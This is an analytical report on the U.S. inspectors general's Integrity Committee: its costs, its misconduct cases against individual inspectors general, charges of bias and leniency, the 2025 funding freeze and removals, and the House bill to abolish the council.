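| 2022 | $0.80 million | $0.78 million | $1.58 million |
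| 2023 | $0.80 million | $0.82 million | $1.62 million |
| 2024 | $1.30 million | $0.86 million | $2.20 million |
| 2025 | $1.30 million | $0.86 million | $2.20 million |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 include $40,000 a year for the case management system. In 2023 the investigations cost $1.2 million, 50% more than planned, and the committee raised its estimates.

Investigations cost roughly $4.75 million between October 2020 and March 2025, based on actual spending for 2023 and planned spending for the other years. That is a little over $300,000 for each of the 15 investigations the committee completed. The actual cost per case could be somewhat different, because some of the money went to investigations that were unfinished.

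The bills contain too little information to judge whether the price was fair. In two of the five cases, the assisting offices listed their investigators' hours and hourly rates. In two others, the committee had a spreadsheet of labour costs for each quarter, without hours, rates or pay grades. In the last, the office sent a letter with only a total. The committee approved every request without recording any review, and its lawyer told GAO that it had never refused one. The committee depends on volunteers, so it has a reason not to argue with them about money. The council is now preparing a standard form.

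### Borrowed investigators or permanent ones

The Defense and Agriculture inspectors general have specially trained staff for investigating senior officials. GAO compared both offices with the committee.

| | Integrity Committee | Defense OIG | Agriculture OIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Another inspector general's office | Its own unit, or another investigative body in the department, such as a military service's inspector general | Its own unit |
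| How managers follow the case | Monthly reports from the assisting office, often missing in the five files | Frequent updates to the office's leaders, and reviews of investigations by other bodies | Frequent briefings and close supervision |
| What the public sees | The final report, with the assisting office's report attached | Usually the final report if the office substantiates an allegation | A summary in the report to Congress |

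Managers in both departments can ask their own employees why a case has stalled, and can reassign it if the answer is poor. But GAO does not report how long their investigations take, so the comparison does not prove that permanent staff are faster. The two offices also have an easier task in one respect, because they investigate officials of the department they oversee, while the committee's investigators examine a colleague of their own boss. The committee publishes more than the Agriculture office does.

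The committee could probably afford a unit of its own. It has three employees and a lawyer on loan, and its staff budget is $860,000. That is $215,000 to $290,000 per person, depending on whether the budget covers the lawyer. At those rates, the $1.3 million for investigations would pay for four to six investigators. Together they would have to complete three or four cases a year to match the committee's recent output.

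A permanent unit could start work the day the committee refers a case. Its members would learn the law on inspectors general and would answer to the committee's chair. They would not have to return to an office whose head might need the accused's goodwill.

Permanent staff would have their own problems. Complaints do not arrive evenly, so the unit would sometimes be idle and sometimes overwhelmed. A handful of people could not cover every specialism, from classified programmes to complicated contracts. The council would employ them, and the inspectors general they might investigate run the council and vote on its budget. If the White House budget office withheld the council's money again, as it did in autumn 2025, the unit might have to stop work mid-case. The unit would probably also need Congress to give it subpoena power, since assisting offices now use their own.

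As a middle option, the U.S. Code already lets agencies lend employees to the committee to conduct an investigation "subject to the control and direction" of its chair. The chair could bring in three or four investigators from different offices for two years at a time, assign them to cases and require them to report directly and regularly. The chair would then not have to search for investigators for every case, and would have the authority that officials say they lack over assisting offices. Each investigator would still eventually return to an inspector general's office, so the chair would have to keep them away from cases involving that office or any other where they hoped to work.

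## Turning a finding into a consequence

The Integrity Committee can find that an inspector general committed misconduct, but it cannot fire, suspend or reprimand anyone. It may only recommend discipline, according to the Congressional Research Service. The appointing authority decides whether to impose it, and Congress and the press can pressure that authority to act.

The appointing authority often has a stake in whether an inspector general stays. A president might want to keep one who causes the administration little trouble, and an agency head might welcome an excuse to remove one who causes a lot. A committee report can help outsiders judge whether a removal is justified. In May 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, told Congress that it would suspend its longtime inspector general, A. Roy Lavik. The suspension could have looked self-serving,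 but the committee had already found that Lavik engaged in "substantial misconduct", including wrongly disclosing the identities of whistleblowers.

Presidents can remove an inspector general without a finding by the committee, and they do not have to act on the committee's findings. President Trump removed Steve Linick as the State Department's inspector general in 2020 without any finding by the committee, as Jason Foster's *Watchdogs to Biden* points out. Linick had earlier been the first inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The committee did find misconduct by his successor there, Laura Wertheimer, but no president removed her.

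### Four inspectors general

| Inspector general | Took office under | Length of investigation | Main findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura Wertheimer, Federal Housing Finance Agency | Obama | About three years | Abuse of authority, intimidation of staff | Resigned in 2021 while the White House had the report |
| Martin Dickman, Railroad Retirement Board | Clinton | Under 15 months | Abusive treatment of staff | Biden removed him in April 2024 |
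| Gail Ennis, Social Security Administration | Trump | About two years | Abuse of authority, interference with an investigation | Retired in June 2024 |
| Joseph Cuffari, Department of Homeland Security | Trump | At least two and a half years | Misleading Congress, abuse of authority, gross waste | Still in office in February 2025 |

Wertheimer's case grew out of whistleblower complaints that began in 2017 and a Republican inquiry in Congress. According to The Hill's *Report finds federal housing agency official ‘abused her authority’*, the committee found that she had retaliated against employees who cooperated with that inquiry. Law & Crime reported that she called one employee "Weasel" in front of others and gave senior staff a children's book titled *Weasels*. She also resisted the investigation, and Mark Greenblatt, who chaired the council in 2024, later called her cooperation the worst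 "you could possibly imagine".

The investigation lasted three years, according to Schweller's *Senators Call for Removal of FHFA Inspector General* (2021). On April 14, 2021, the committee told President Biden that such misconduct warranted considering discipline "up to and including removal". Wertheimer's lawyer called her "a superlative IG", according to Government Executive's *White House Is Reviewing Recommendation to Fire Housing Finance Inspector General* (2021). In June, with the White House review apparently unfinished, she announced she would leave on July 30. She said she was leaving because Biden had fired the agency's director, but The Hill's *Housing inspector general resigns amid pressure after scathing report* notes that her announcement came a day after a story about growing pressure to remove her.

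Dickman is the only one of the four whom a president removed. He had been inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays pensions to railway workers, since October 1994. The committee opened its investigation in January 2023. BLET, a rail union, summarised press reports that investigators found evidence of slurs, belittling of employees and attempts to impede their work. Luczak's *Biden Fires RRB Inspector General* reports that Biden notified the Speaker of the House on March 29, 2024 that he was firing Dickman, who left on April 28. That gave Congress exactly the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

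Dickman's lawyer, Justin Weddle, objected in the Washington Examiner's *IG ousted by Biden pushes back on removal* that the committee had sent the White House "unvetted and anonymous allegations" and had not let Dickman respond to its report. If Dickman had no chance to respond, the committee broke its own rules, which give the accused ten days to comment on a draft. A president can remove an inspector general whether or not the committee followed its rules, so Dickman's firing does not show that the procedure was fair.

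Ennis was a member of the Integrity Committee when it began investigating her. In the spring of 2022, the Washington Post reported that her office's anti-fraud programme had imposed huge penalties on disabled and elderly people. The committee opened an inquiry, and Ennis had to recuse herself, according to the Portland Press Herald. But she stayed on the committee, and a lawsuit by Cuffari and three colleagues still named her as a member in April 2023.

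The published findings about Ennis concern her behaviour during the inquiry into the anti-fraud programme. The committee concluded that she had abused her authority and interfered with the investigation, according to NewsNation's *Social Security watchdog abused her authority*. She had refused an interview and ordered subordinates to limit the investigators' access to information.

By then she had also lost support in Congress. Government Executive's *Senate finance chair calls for inspector general's ouster* (2024) reported that Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, asked Biden to remove her in February 2024. Ennis received the Integrity Committee's draft report in May and wrote to Biden on May 31 that she would retire on June 29. Her spokesman told the Anchorage Daily News, in *Embattled Social Security watchdog to resign after a tumultuous tenure* (2024), that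 the draft had not prompted her decision.

In a farewell letter to Congress, Ennis (2024) defended her record without mentioning the findings. Critics had complained that her office was completing fewer audits. She replied that this was deliberate, because teams were working on larger audits that looked for the causes of problems, and she counted 257 audits in five years. Her reply to the critics is reasonable, but it is irrelevant to whether she obstructed an investigation.

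Both women gave other reasons for leaving, but the timing suggests that a finding can push someone out even when the president does nothing. This pressure had less effect on Cuffari, who had strong supporters in Congress.

### The Cuffari case

Cuffari took over the Homeland Security inspector general's office in 2019, after it had retracted its 13 flattering disaster reports. He had previously been a special agent for the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office said in a 2013 memo that he "ran afoul" of ethics rules and other requirements in 2012. House Oversight Democrats made the memo public nine years later, in *Chairs Maloney and Thompson Release 2013 DOJ OIG Memo* (2022). The Integrity Committee found that Cuffari had misled the Senate during his confirmation by not disclosing that he knew he was under investigation when he left the Justice Department.

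The rest of the case mainly concerned Cuffari's quarrel with his staff. He and his deputy, Jennifer Costello, each complained to the committee about the other. In May 2020 his office hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Costello and two colleagues, and he fired Costello about a month later, according to POGO's *DHS Watchdog Settles Whistleblower Reprisal Case for $1.17 Million*. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a nonprofit whose director had urged Biden to fire Cuffari.) The law firm cost about $1.4 million, more than four times the average cost of a committee investigation. In 2023 the office paid Costello another $1.17 million to settle her retaliation claim.

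The committee sent its findings and a 187-page investigative report to Biden on October 2, 2024. POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds* quotes from both. The committee concluded that Cuffari had abused his authority by ordering a retaliatory investigation and had grossly wasted public money on it. It also found that he misled Congress by calling himself a "mere witness" in the law firm's inquiry, when he had received updates on its progress and pressed someone to give the firm an interview.

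The finding about Cuffari's answers to Congress is more secure than the finding of retaliation, because anyone with the documents can compare his answers with what he did. The retaliation finding depends on his motive, for which the committee had what it called "clear circumstantial evidence". The committee did not accept everything his accusers said. It found no merit in the allegations against Costello's two colleagues, but concluded that Costello had "wrongfully resisted" Cuffari's leadership and disparaged him to the staff.

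Cuffari argued that he had essentially no choice but to hire the firm. The committee answered that its staff had offered to help him find another inspector general's office to investigate. He and his colleagues also challenged the committee in court in *Fredricks v. Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency* (2023), raising constitutional objections as well as complaints about its procedures. The lawsuit alleged that Allison Lerner, while vice chair of the council, had encouraged two senior officials in Cuffari's office to try to defeat his nomination. The Daily Signal's *Is This Unelected Panel Targeting Trump-Appointed Inspectors General?* quotes the lawsuit's claim that she did not recuse herself from the later investigations.

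The allegation against Lerner is serious because she later chaired the council, which let her pick members of the committee. If it is true, she should have stayed out of anything to do with Cuffari, but it would not make his answers to the Senate any more accurate. The lawsuit did not stop the investigation. In early June 2024 the committee sent Cuffari a draft report and gave him until about August 2 to comment, far longer than the usual ten days.

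The committee referred three other allegations to the president without investigating them. According to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Members Raskin and Thompson Call for Removal of Inspector General Cuffari* (2024), they were that Cuffari had:

- weakened and delayed reports on sexual harassment at the department and domestic abuse by its personnel;
- failed to tell Congress promptly that the Secret Service had deleted text messages that might have been relevant to the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021;
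- deleted work-related text messages of his own.

The committee doubted that Cuffari would cooperate and did not want to delay the findings it already had. That was probably sensible by October 2024, but it sets a bad precedent. If inspectors general can avoid investigation of some allegations by resisting investigation of others, they have an incentive to resist.

Biden received the report five weeks before the presidential election. Two months later, Government Executive (2024) found no indication that he would act. He would have had to notify Congress by December 21 to complete a removal before he left office on January 20.

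The committee's slowness helped to create this problem, because it gave the White House a reason to wait and then left it little time to act. The committee was investigating Cuffari's office by March 2022, so if it had met its 150-day limit, it would have finished with at least the original allegations by the end of that August. When reporters asked in 2022 about removing Cuffari, Biden's press secretary replied that the matter was under investigation.

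President Trump, who had nominated Cuffari, kept him when he removed 18 other establishment IGs in early 2025. That February, in *From the Desk of Inspector General*, Cuffari (2025) told Congress that his office had recently reported more than $9 billion in questioned costs and funds the department could put to better use.

### Accusations of political targeting

On July 23, 2024, while Cuffari still had the draft, a House subcommittee questioned Greenblatt about the council. The House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Oversight of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency* (2024), contains most of the main complaints about the Integrity Committee.

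Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, argued that the committee's definition of wrongdoing was too subjective. In his view, nobody could say exactly what made misconduct "significant", and he wanted to know where the "bright lines" were. Greenblatt replied that the committee had extensive written procedures and that inspectors general make difficult judgments under imprecise laws every day. But vague terms make it easier to treat similar people differently without anyone noticing. Biggs partly blamed Congress, which never defined wrongdoing in the statute. The committee could reduce the problem without new legislation by publishing anonymized summaries of conduct it has and has not counted as wrongdoing.

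Biggs also asked whether the accused had a right to see evidence in their favour, as criminal defendants do. Greenblatt did not know, but guaranteed that the committee would not withhold such evidence. He was in a poor position to guarantee this because, as he told the same hearing, he did not attend the committee's meetings.

Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, objected, as Cuffari's lawsuit had, that the accused had to refute a complaint to avoid an investigation. Greenblatt called that stage a courtesy and said the committee often dropped a complaint after reading the reply. Hageman also asked whether the council's leaders could use the committee to undo a president's appointments. The committee's chair at the time, Kimberly Howell, was the inspector general of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, and Greenblatt did not think she was a federal employee. He rejected Hageman's suggestion.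 The Cuffari case soon supported him, because Cuffari stayed in office after the committee recommended action up to removal.

Other Republicans alleged bias more directly. In a letter from the Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, lawmakers passed on whistleblowers' claims that the committee might be targeting Cuffari's office for political reasons. Yet in an April 2021 letter, Johnson and Chuck Grassley had relied on the committee's findings against Wertheimer, an Obama nominee (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, 2021). Johnson may have thought the evidence against Wertheimer was stronger. Democrats had loyalties too. Jamie Raskin and Bennie Thompson, who praised the Cuffari report as independent and nonpartisan, had spent years investigating Cuffari.

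The four cases do not show a simple partisan pattern. The committee found against all four of the accused, two of whom took office under Democratic presidents and two under Trump. Ennis, a Trump nominee, was a member of the committee for part of its investigation of Cuffari. Biden does not appear to have used the committee's reports to purge Trump's appointees, since he fired a man who had served since the Clinton administration and left Cuffari in place.

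Still, two findings on each side do not prove that the committee is fair. If inspectors general from one party had attracted far more credible complaints, equal numbers of findings would suggest bias in their favour. Political pressure could also affect the timing of a case without affecting the verdict. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Pete Sessions, first said Greenblatt had affirmed that the council would not act before the two men met in mid-September. When Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether they had agreed to withhold action, Sessions said they had not. Greenblatt confirmed that he had only predicted how long the committee would need.

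### Accusations of leniency

Critics on both sides also complain that inspectors general protect one another. Foster wrote that inspectors general tend to defer to each other, and thought it remarkable that the committee had raised the possibility of firing Wertheimer.

Connolly told the hearing that he and another member of Congress had filed a complaint accusing an inspector general of nepotism, retaliation, drinking and collusion over the scope of an investigation. Months later, he said, the committee replied that it had found nothing, with almost no explanation. The committee may have been right, but Connolly had no way to tell. Congress has since required fuller answers to its members. Connolly warned that if inspectors general could not police themselves, Congress would "do it for you". Two years later, a House bill proposed to abolish the council. The nonprofits that signed CREW's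 *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026) opposed the bill.

Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, gave a different example. His staff had found what they considered errors in a report by the Defense Department's inspector general on the late deployment of the National Guard on January 6. They asked the council whether inspectors general ever retract or revise reports, and the council forwarded their email to that inspector general. Greenblatt took responsibility and said the council sometimes defers to individual inspectors general so as not to "step on the toes" of its members. The Integrity Committee was not involved, but its members come from the same council.

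A case from AbilityOne is more direct evidence. AbilityOne is a federal programme that buys goods and services from nonprofits employing people who are blind or disabled. In February 2021 someone complained that its inspector general, Thomas Lehrich, was using baseless investigations to target employees he disliked. Lehrich resigned that July. The committee's investigators, from the Veterans Affairs office, later added his deputy, Stefania Porter, to the investigation. She had helped remove an employee and went on to become inspector general herself. In November 2024 the investigators concluded that all the allegations against both were substantiated.

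The committee partly disagreed. CIGIE's *Report of Findings for Integrity Committee Case 21-019* (2025) found that Lehrich, who had already left, had abused his authority and tried to influence audits. The committee made no findings against Porter, who was still in office. It did not find enough evidence that either of them had committed a prohibited personnel practice, or that Porter's statements to the investigators fell short of the integrity expected of her.

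That looks lenient, but the committee may have had some reason for caution about the employee's removal. The investigators called it at least partly retaliatory, but on the legal question they wrote in their summary that it "might be considered" whistleblower retaliation. They described Porter's interviews, without hedging, as inconsistent and at times contrary to the evidence, so the decision not to fault her for those is harder to accept. The decision came one day short of four years after the first complaint. This case and the two reversals in the accused's favour that GAO found in its five files make it reasonable to suspect the committee of leniency.

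Slow investigations can also benefit the accused. At the hearing, James Comer, chair of the full House Oversight Committee, said six investigations had passed the 150-day limit, four of them dating from 2022 or earlier. Greenblatt mainly blamed inspectors general who would not cooperate. This is plausible, since the committee or its investigators reported some resistance in all four main cases. It is also damning, because inspectors general expect the agencies they oversee to hand over records.

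The four cases are well known because the committee found misconduct, so they cannot show whether leniency is common. Leniency would mostly appear among the complaints the committee closed. Outside attention may also have affected which cases went forward. Republican investigators in Congress had pursued Wertheimer, the Washington Post had exposed Ennis's programme, and Democrats and POGO had criticised Cuffari. The committee may be tougher when others are watching, or serious misconduct may attract both journalists and investigators.

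### Evidence that could settle the dispute

We would learn little about partisan bias just by counting investigations of each party's appointees. Suppose the committee considers equal numbers of cases against each party's appointees but investigates one side twice as often. The expected split among 15 investigations would be ten to five, but a fair committee would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. To detect this degree of bias with reasonable confidence, researchers would need around 40 investigations, which would take the committee about 12 years at its recent pace. Many inspectors general are also appointed by an agency head and have no obvious party, which would leave even fewer cases to compare.

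The 460 cases that GAO counted would be much more useful. GAO or another outsider could remove names, agencies and appointing presidents from the files and ask experienced investigators to judge which allegations deserved investigation. If they would have investigated many cases that the committee closed, that would suggest leniency. If those cases mostly involved one party's appointees, that would suggest political bias. The files should include a sample of the complaints that never became cases, since leniency or political bias could also affect which complaints become cases.

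The committee's votes would also help show whether its decisions are fair. If the FBI and ethics office members regularly voted to investigate while the four inspectors general voted to close, loyalty to colleagues would be a likely explanation. Regular agreement between the two groups would be weaker evidence of fairness, because the outsiders might have learned to defer to the majority.

At the hearing, Greenblatt offered to introduce members of Congress to the committee's four inspectors general, whom he called some of the best in the profession. He may well be right, but meeting them would not show members how they had decided cases.

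### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Outsiders cannot run these tests now because the files are confidential, for good reasons. Witnesses in the Cuffari investigation asked for confidentiality because they feared retaliation by the people running the office. Confidentiality also protects innocent inspectors general. The committee investigates few complaints, and if it announced every complaint it received, anybody with a grudge could damage an inspector general's reputation by filing one.

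But secrecy does less good once a case is widely known. Lerner told Congress and the White House in 2022 that the council had opened the Ennis investigation, and newspapers reported it. Faith Williams of POGO later told Federal News Network that the council still would not confirm the investigation. By then the silence could hardly protect Ennis's reputation, and it left her employees unsure whether anyone was dealing with their complaints. Comer argued that a long, opaque investigation can taint an office's work for years even if its inspector general did nothing wrong.

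Findings can also be hard to get. The Washington Post obtained the Ennis report, and American Oversight, a nonprofit, filed a records request for it in July 2024. The committee's public list identifies reports only by number, so readers must open each one to learn whom it concerns.

The committee could disclose more and still protect complainants. It could keep complaints confidential but confirm that an investigation exists once the investigation has missed its 150-day deadline, unless disclosure would endanger a witness. When it publishes a report, it could name the agency and later add what the appointing authority did, which the council's executive chair already has to tell the committee.

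## Protecting the council from political control

A president can ignore the Integrity Committee's findings, and can also try to change the council it belongs to. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has replaced many of the council's members and closed it for 48 days by withholding its money. House Republicans have advanced a bill to abolish the council.

### Replacing the members

The president appoints about half of the council's inspectors general. Sources differ slightly on how many of them President Trump has removed since early 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports 18, CREW reports 17 within days of his return to office, and Government Executive's *Inspector general group to be led by former Trump administration adviser* (2026) reports 19 by March 2026.

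Eight of the removed inspectors general sued. In *Storch v. Hegseth* (2025), a federal judge was certain they would succeed in arguing that the removals broke the Inspector General Act, according to CREW. But the judge declined to reinstate them, the Washington Examiner reported in September 2025. Reinstatement might not have lasted, because the president could have given Congress 30 days' notice and removed them again. The notice rule can delay a removal and force a president to explain it, but a determined president can still go through with it.

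The administration and the Senate have been slow to fill the empty posts. At the end of 2025, 29 of 72 inspector general positions were vacant, including 55% of the 38 that the president fills. CREW found the same number vacant in July 2026. An acting head can keep an office running, but one who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the administration. In September, Trump nominated Mark Priebe, who had recently served as acting inspector general at the Education Department, for the permanent post there. *Trump's new Education IG nominee continues dizzying run of leadership changes* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that Priebe had defended the mass firing.

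Most of the replacements the Senate had confirmed by March 2026 had previously worked in Trump's administration, according to Government Executive. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) describes most of them as having questionable independence, close ties to the administration or a history of unethical conduct. In early December, Senate committees were advancing six more nominees before Democrats take over the Senate in January, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). One of the six co-wrote a chapter on managing the bureaucracy for Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term.

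A political background is only indirect evidence of how someone will behave, but a letter from Platte Moring, the Defense Department's inspector general, is more direct. In April 2026 he told CREW that his office would not investigate a matter that the defense secretary "indicated that he had decided not to pursue". An inspector general can have many good reasons to decline a case, but he should not decline one because the official he oversees doesn't want it pursued.

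### Fewer reviewers and a different committee

The immediate problem for peer review is a shortage of staff. The average inspector general's office at a cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to a report by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, *Oversight diminished* (2026), cited in Newhouse (2026), *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. *Oversight diminished* also found that these offices were completing fewer audits and investigations. An office that has lost a fifth of its staff will be less willing to lend people to review or investigate a colleague. The Integrity Committee's chair has already told Congress that staff cuts at the offices delayed the committee's investigations.

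Who decides matters more in misconduct cases. The council's elected chair picks four of the committee's six members, and so can shape its majority. Trump appointed three of the current four, March Bell, William Kirk and John Walk, after removing their predecessors in January 2025. The two outside members can resist favouritism among inspectors general, but they come from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics, and the president appoints the heads of both. The committee's design offers some protection against inspectors general who want to shield a friend, but much less against a president who wants to shield one inspector general and punish another.

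The committee's published numbers show no sudden change so far. From October 2025 to March 2026, it received 1,508 complaints and referred 41 for review, according to CREW. That is about 2.7%, close to the 2.8% that became cases in the previous few years. But the numbers do not show who the 41 complaints were about, and the period ended just before the council's leadership changed.

### Cheryl Mason's election

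Cheryl Mason was advising Doug Collins, the secretary of Veterans Affairs, when Trump nominated her as the department's inspector general. She had earlier chaired the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. The Senate confirmed her 53 to 45, with only Democrats opposed, according to Federal Times' *Senate confirms senior VA advisor to become next department watchdog*. Less than eight months after she was sworn in, the council announced her election as chair in *The Honorable Cheryl L. Mason Elected Chairperson* (2026). She took over on April 6 from Tammy Hull of the Postal Service, who had been acting chair since January 2025.

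Nobody ran against her. Government Executive, citing the Washington Post, reported that Hull did not want the job after the administration had blocked the council's money. If so, the administration got a chair it could accept by making the post unattractive to others, and did not need a majority of sympathetic members.

The chair's powers extend beyond the Integrity Committee. When a military operation abroad lasts more than 60 days, the law requires the council to name an inspector general to lead oversight of the operation. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* that the council announced its choice for that war in June 2026, after a senator had asked about it.

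Mark Greenblatt, the former chair whom Trump had removed as the Interior Department's inspector general, warned that a former political appointee in the post "runs the risk of subverting independence in favor of partisanship". Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, called Mason unfit to be an independent watchdog.

The new appointees can reasonably answer some of the criticism. Someone who has worked inside a department may know where its money goes missing. Newhouse (2026), in *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"*, reports that one acting inspector general welcomed the administration's attention to fraud and called this "the best time" to be in the profession. Inspectors general who owe their jobs to a president also sometimes speak out. Joseph Cuffari, whom Trump nominated and kept, told Congress in early 2026 that officials had "systematically obstructed" his office's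 work.

Mason's early record as chair also offers little support for her critics. In her reply to GAO's study of the Integrity Committee, she called it "critical that a mechanism exists" to hold inspectors general accountable. She agreed to carry out GAO's recommendations, which a chair who wanted the committee to fail could have resisted.

Then in October, *Trump's IG pick at the VA is 'watering down' oversight* (Newhouse, 2026) reported complaints from some employees in Mason's office. These are only allegations, but they expose a gap in the design. If one of those employees complained to the Integrity Committee, the people deciding how to respond would hold seats that the council's chair fills. An inspector general who chairs the council should have no say in who judges a complaint against them.

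Mason was elected only to finish her predecessor's term, which ends on December 31, 2026. The members were due to hold another election for the two years that follow.

### Withholding the money

In September 2025 the council had more than $27 million in its account, with no deadline for spending it. But a federal agency may spend only what OMB apportions, or releases for use. OMB decided four days before the new fiscal year not to release any money to the council.

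The council closed on October 1. According to CREW, it sent its staff home, suspended the Integrity Committee, stopped its training programmes and took Oversight.gov offline. It also shut down more than two dozen websites and hotlines that it ran for individual inspectors general, which cut off a route for reporting fraud at agencies across the government. Mike Ware, the former inspector general of the Small Business Administration, told CBS News that the closure would eliminate shared tools for finding fraud in government data and training for a workforce of 14,000.

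OMB defended the decision by calling inspectors general "corrupt, partisan", and said some had lied to the public. CREW notes that OMB gave no evidence. Greenblatt alleged that the administration was cutting off the council because it had reviewed an inspector general appointed in Trump's first term, a description that fits Cuffari. Trump had fired Greenblatt, so he was not a neutral witness, but other inspectors general could easily draw the same conclusion and become more cautious about investigating a president's favourites.

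Some Republicans objected too. Senators Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins pressed for the money's release, and Bogardus (2025), in *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog council*, reported "rare concern" from James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee. After 48 days, OMB released nearly $4.3 million, about 16% of what the council had. The council could use it only for salaries, expenses and payments the law required, and OMB could cut off the funding again at the end of January.

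OMB has since released the money one quarter at a time. By the end of January 2025, the council had committed more than $8.8 million of that fiscal year's money. By the end of January 2026, it had committed $3.2 million of the next fiscal year's money, and by the end of May that total was still below $8.8 million.

The closure alone lasted almost a third of the 150 days the law allows for a misconduct investigation, although some investigators would have been unavailable anyway because much of the government shut down that October when Congress had not passed a budget. The quarterly releases could do more lasting harm. The council can't easily promise to pay an assisting office for a year-long investigation if the money could stop in three months. Its leaders also have a new reason every quarter to avoid a fight with OMB. Senators are unlikely to notice if the committee never opens an investigation,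 though they did notice when Oversight.gov went offline.

Allison Lerner, a former chair of the council, argued at a symposium that Congress should give the council its own appropriation, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026). She already favoured the idea before the closure, because collecting a small percentage of every office's budget is difficult to manage. She now also worries that some offices will refuse to pay. Cuts to those offices' budgets could also reduce the council's income. According to CREW, the administration proposed cutting the budgets of the offices at cabinet departments by an average of 12% from their 2024 levels.

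A direct appropriation would solve those problems, and inspectors general would no longer vote on how much to spend on policing one another. But it would not have prevented the 2025 closure, because the council already had the money and OMB apportions direct appropriations too. Congress would also have to require by law that the council's funds become available on October 1 without OMB's approval. Even then, the council would depend on Congress for funding every year, and some members want to abolish it.

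### The bill to abolish the council

The House Oversight Committee (2026) gave the council a deadline of July 15, 2026, for its plan to fix the problems GAO found. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9725 the next day. The bill's sponsors cannot have spent long considering the council's answer, although they say the committee had been raising concerns for almost five years.

Comer then offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026). It would abolish the council a year after becoming law, along with every council function it does not reassign.

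| Task | Who does it now | Under Comer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Handling misconduct complaints against inspectors general | The Integrity Committee | No one |
| Scheduling audit peer reviews and writing the guide | The council | No one |
| Setting inspection standards | The council | OMB's director |
| Mediating disputes over which office handles a case | The council | OMB's director |
| Running Oversight.gov | The council | OMB's director |
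| Training staff | The council | The Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers |
| Choosing the chair of the committee that oversees pandemic spending | The council's chair | The President |

Losing the Integrity Committee would leave the largest gap. People could still report an inspector general's crimes to the Justice Department and retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel. But for gross mismanagement or abuse of authority, they would have to rely on Congress, the agency head or the president. An agency head who investigates the agency's own inspector general has the conflict of interest that Ralph Tarr described in 1982.

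Investigations already under way would probably end too. Comer's text protects pending proceedings "before an office transferred by this Act", but it does not transfer the Integrity Committee.

The law would still require audit peer review. The requirement is in section 404 of title 5, which neither the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026* (2026) nor Comer's text would amend. But nobody would have the job of assigning reviewers, updating the guide or helping to settle disputes over ratings. A weak office could look for a lenient reviewer, or two offices could agree to pass each other. Inspectors general might organise a voluntary schedule to prevent this, though they could not force a reluctant office to follow it.

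Comer's text would bring inspections under closer political control. In the bill as Higgins introduced it, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would have written the inspection standards, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Business Meeting* (2026). Comer's text gave the task to OMB's director, who would write the rules for inspecting the president's agencies while working under the president's direction.

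OMB's role as mediator could also expose the council to political influence. Suppose two inspectors general both claim the right to investigate contracts that a White House adviser arranged. OMB's director might not be able to impose a decision, but could favour the more lenient office or let the dispute drag on.

The bill would give the president direct control over appointments, including that of the pandemic committee's head. The council's chair currently chooses the committee's head, and Hull appointed William Kirk in February 2026, as the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (2026) announced. A separate bill, H.R. 8312, would move the committee's work into the Treasury Department from 2029, under a new inspector general for fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

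### The arguments over the bill

The House Oversight Committee approved the bill on July 22. In the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Comer argued that the council had "ballooned into a bureaucratic mess" and lost the public's trust, and that some inspectors general could not get the help they needed from it. Higgins accused the Integrity Committee of partisan bias and of unlawfully expanding its jurisdiction.

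"Ballooned" is a poor description of an organisation with so few staff, although its operating budget has grown. The complaint about the Integrity Committee is better supported. GAO found very late investigations, weak records and unexplained decisions. It did not find partisan bias, however, and it recommended eight changes, none of which the bill would make.

The committee of inspectors general has no power to block a removal, as Trump showed in 2025. This weakens one possible argument for the bill, that the president already decides whether to discipline most of these officials and that voters can hold a president responsible but not a committee. The committee is useful mainly when a president would rather not act, because it puts the evidence before Congress and eventually the public.

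Fifteen former inspectors general, two of whom had served only in an acting role, opposed the bill in a letter published by POGO (2026). They had served under presidents of both parties and argued that Congress should strengthen the council's current structure. They know the work well, but they are also defending their own institution, which three of them had chaired. They praise the council's peer reviews but do not mention the Integrity Committee or GAO's findings, which were the sponsors' best evidence.

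The nonprofits addressed that evidence more directly. CREW and its allies asked Congress to make sure the council carries out GAO's recommendations, and to give the Integrity Committee the staff and legal powers it needs. In *Don’t Put Independent Watchdog Office Under White House Control*, POGO also opposes the bill but says its support for the council "is not uncritical", and points to reforms it proposed in 2022.

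As of early December, no further action on the bill had been reported since the July vote. If the House and Senate do not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats hold the Senate majority.

### What former leaders would change

Even some of the bill's opponents would move the Integrity Committee out of the council. Lerner told the September symposium that the present system "looks like IGs pitted against IGs", and suggested moving the committee to the Office of Special Counsel, which already conducts similar investigations. Greenblatt agreed that the committee should leave the council but warned that a partisan could lead the agency that takes it over.

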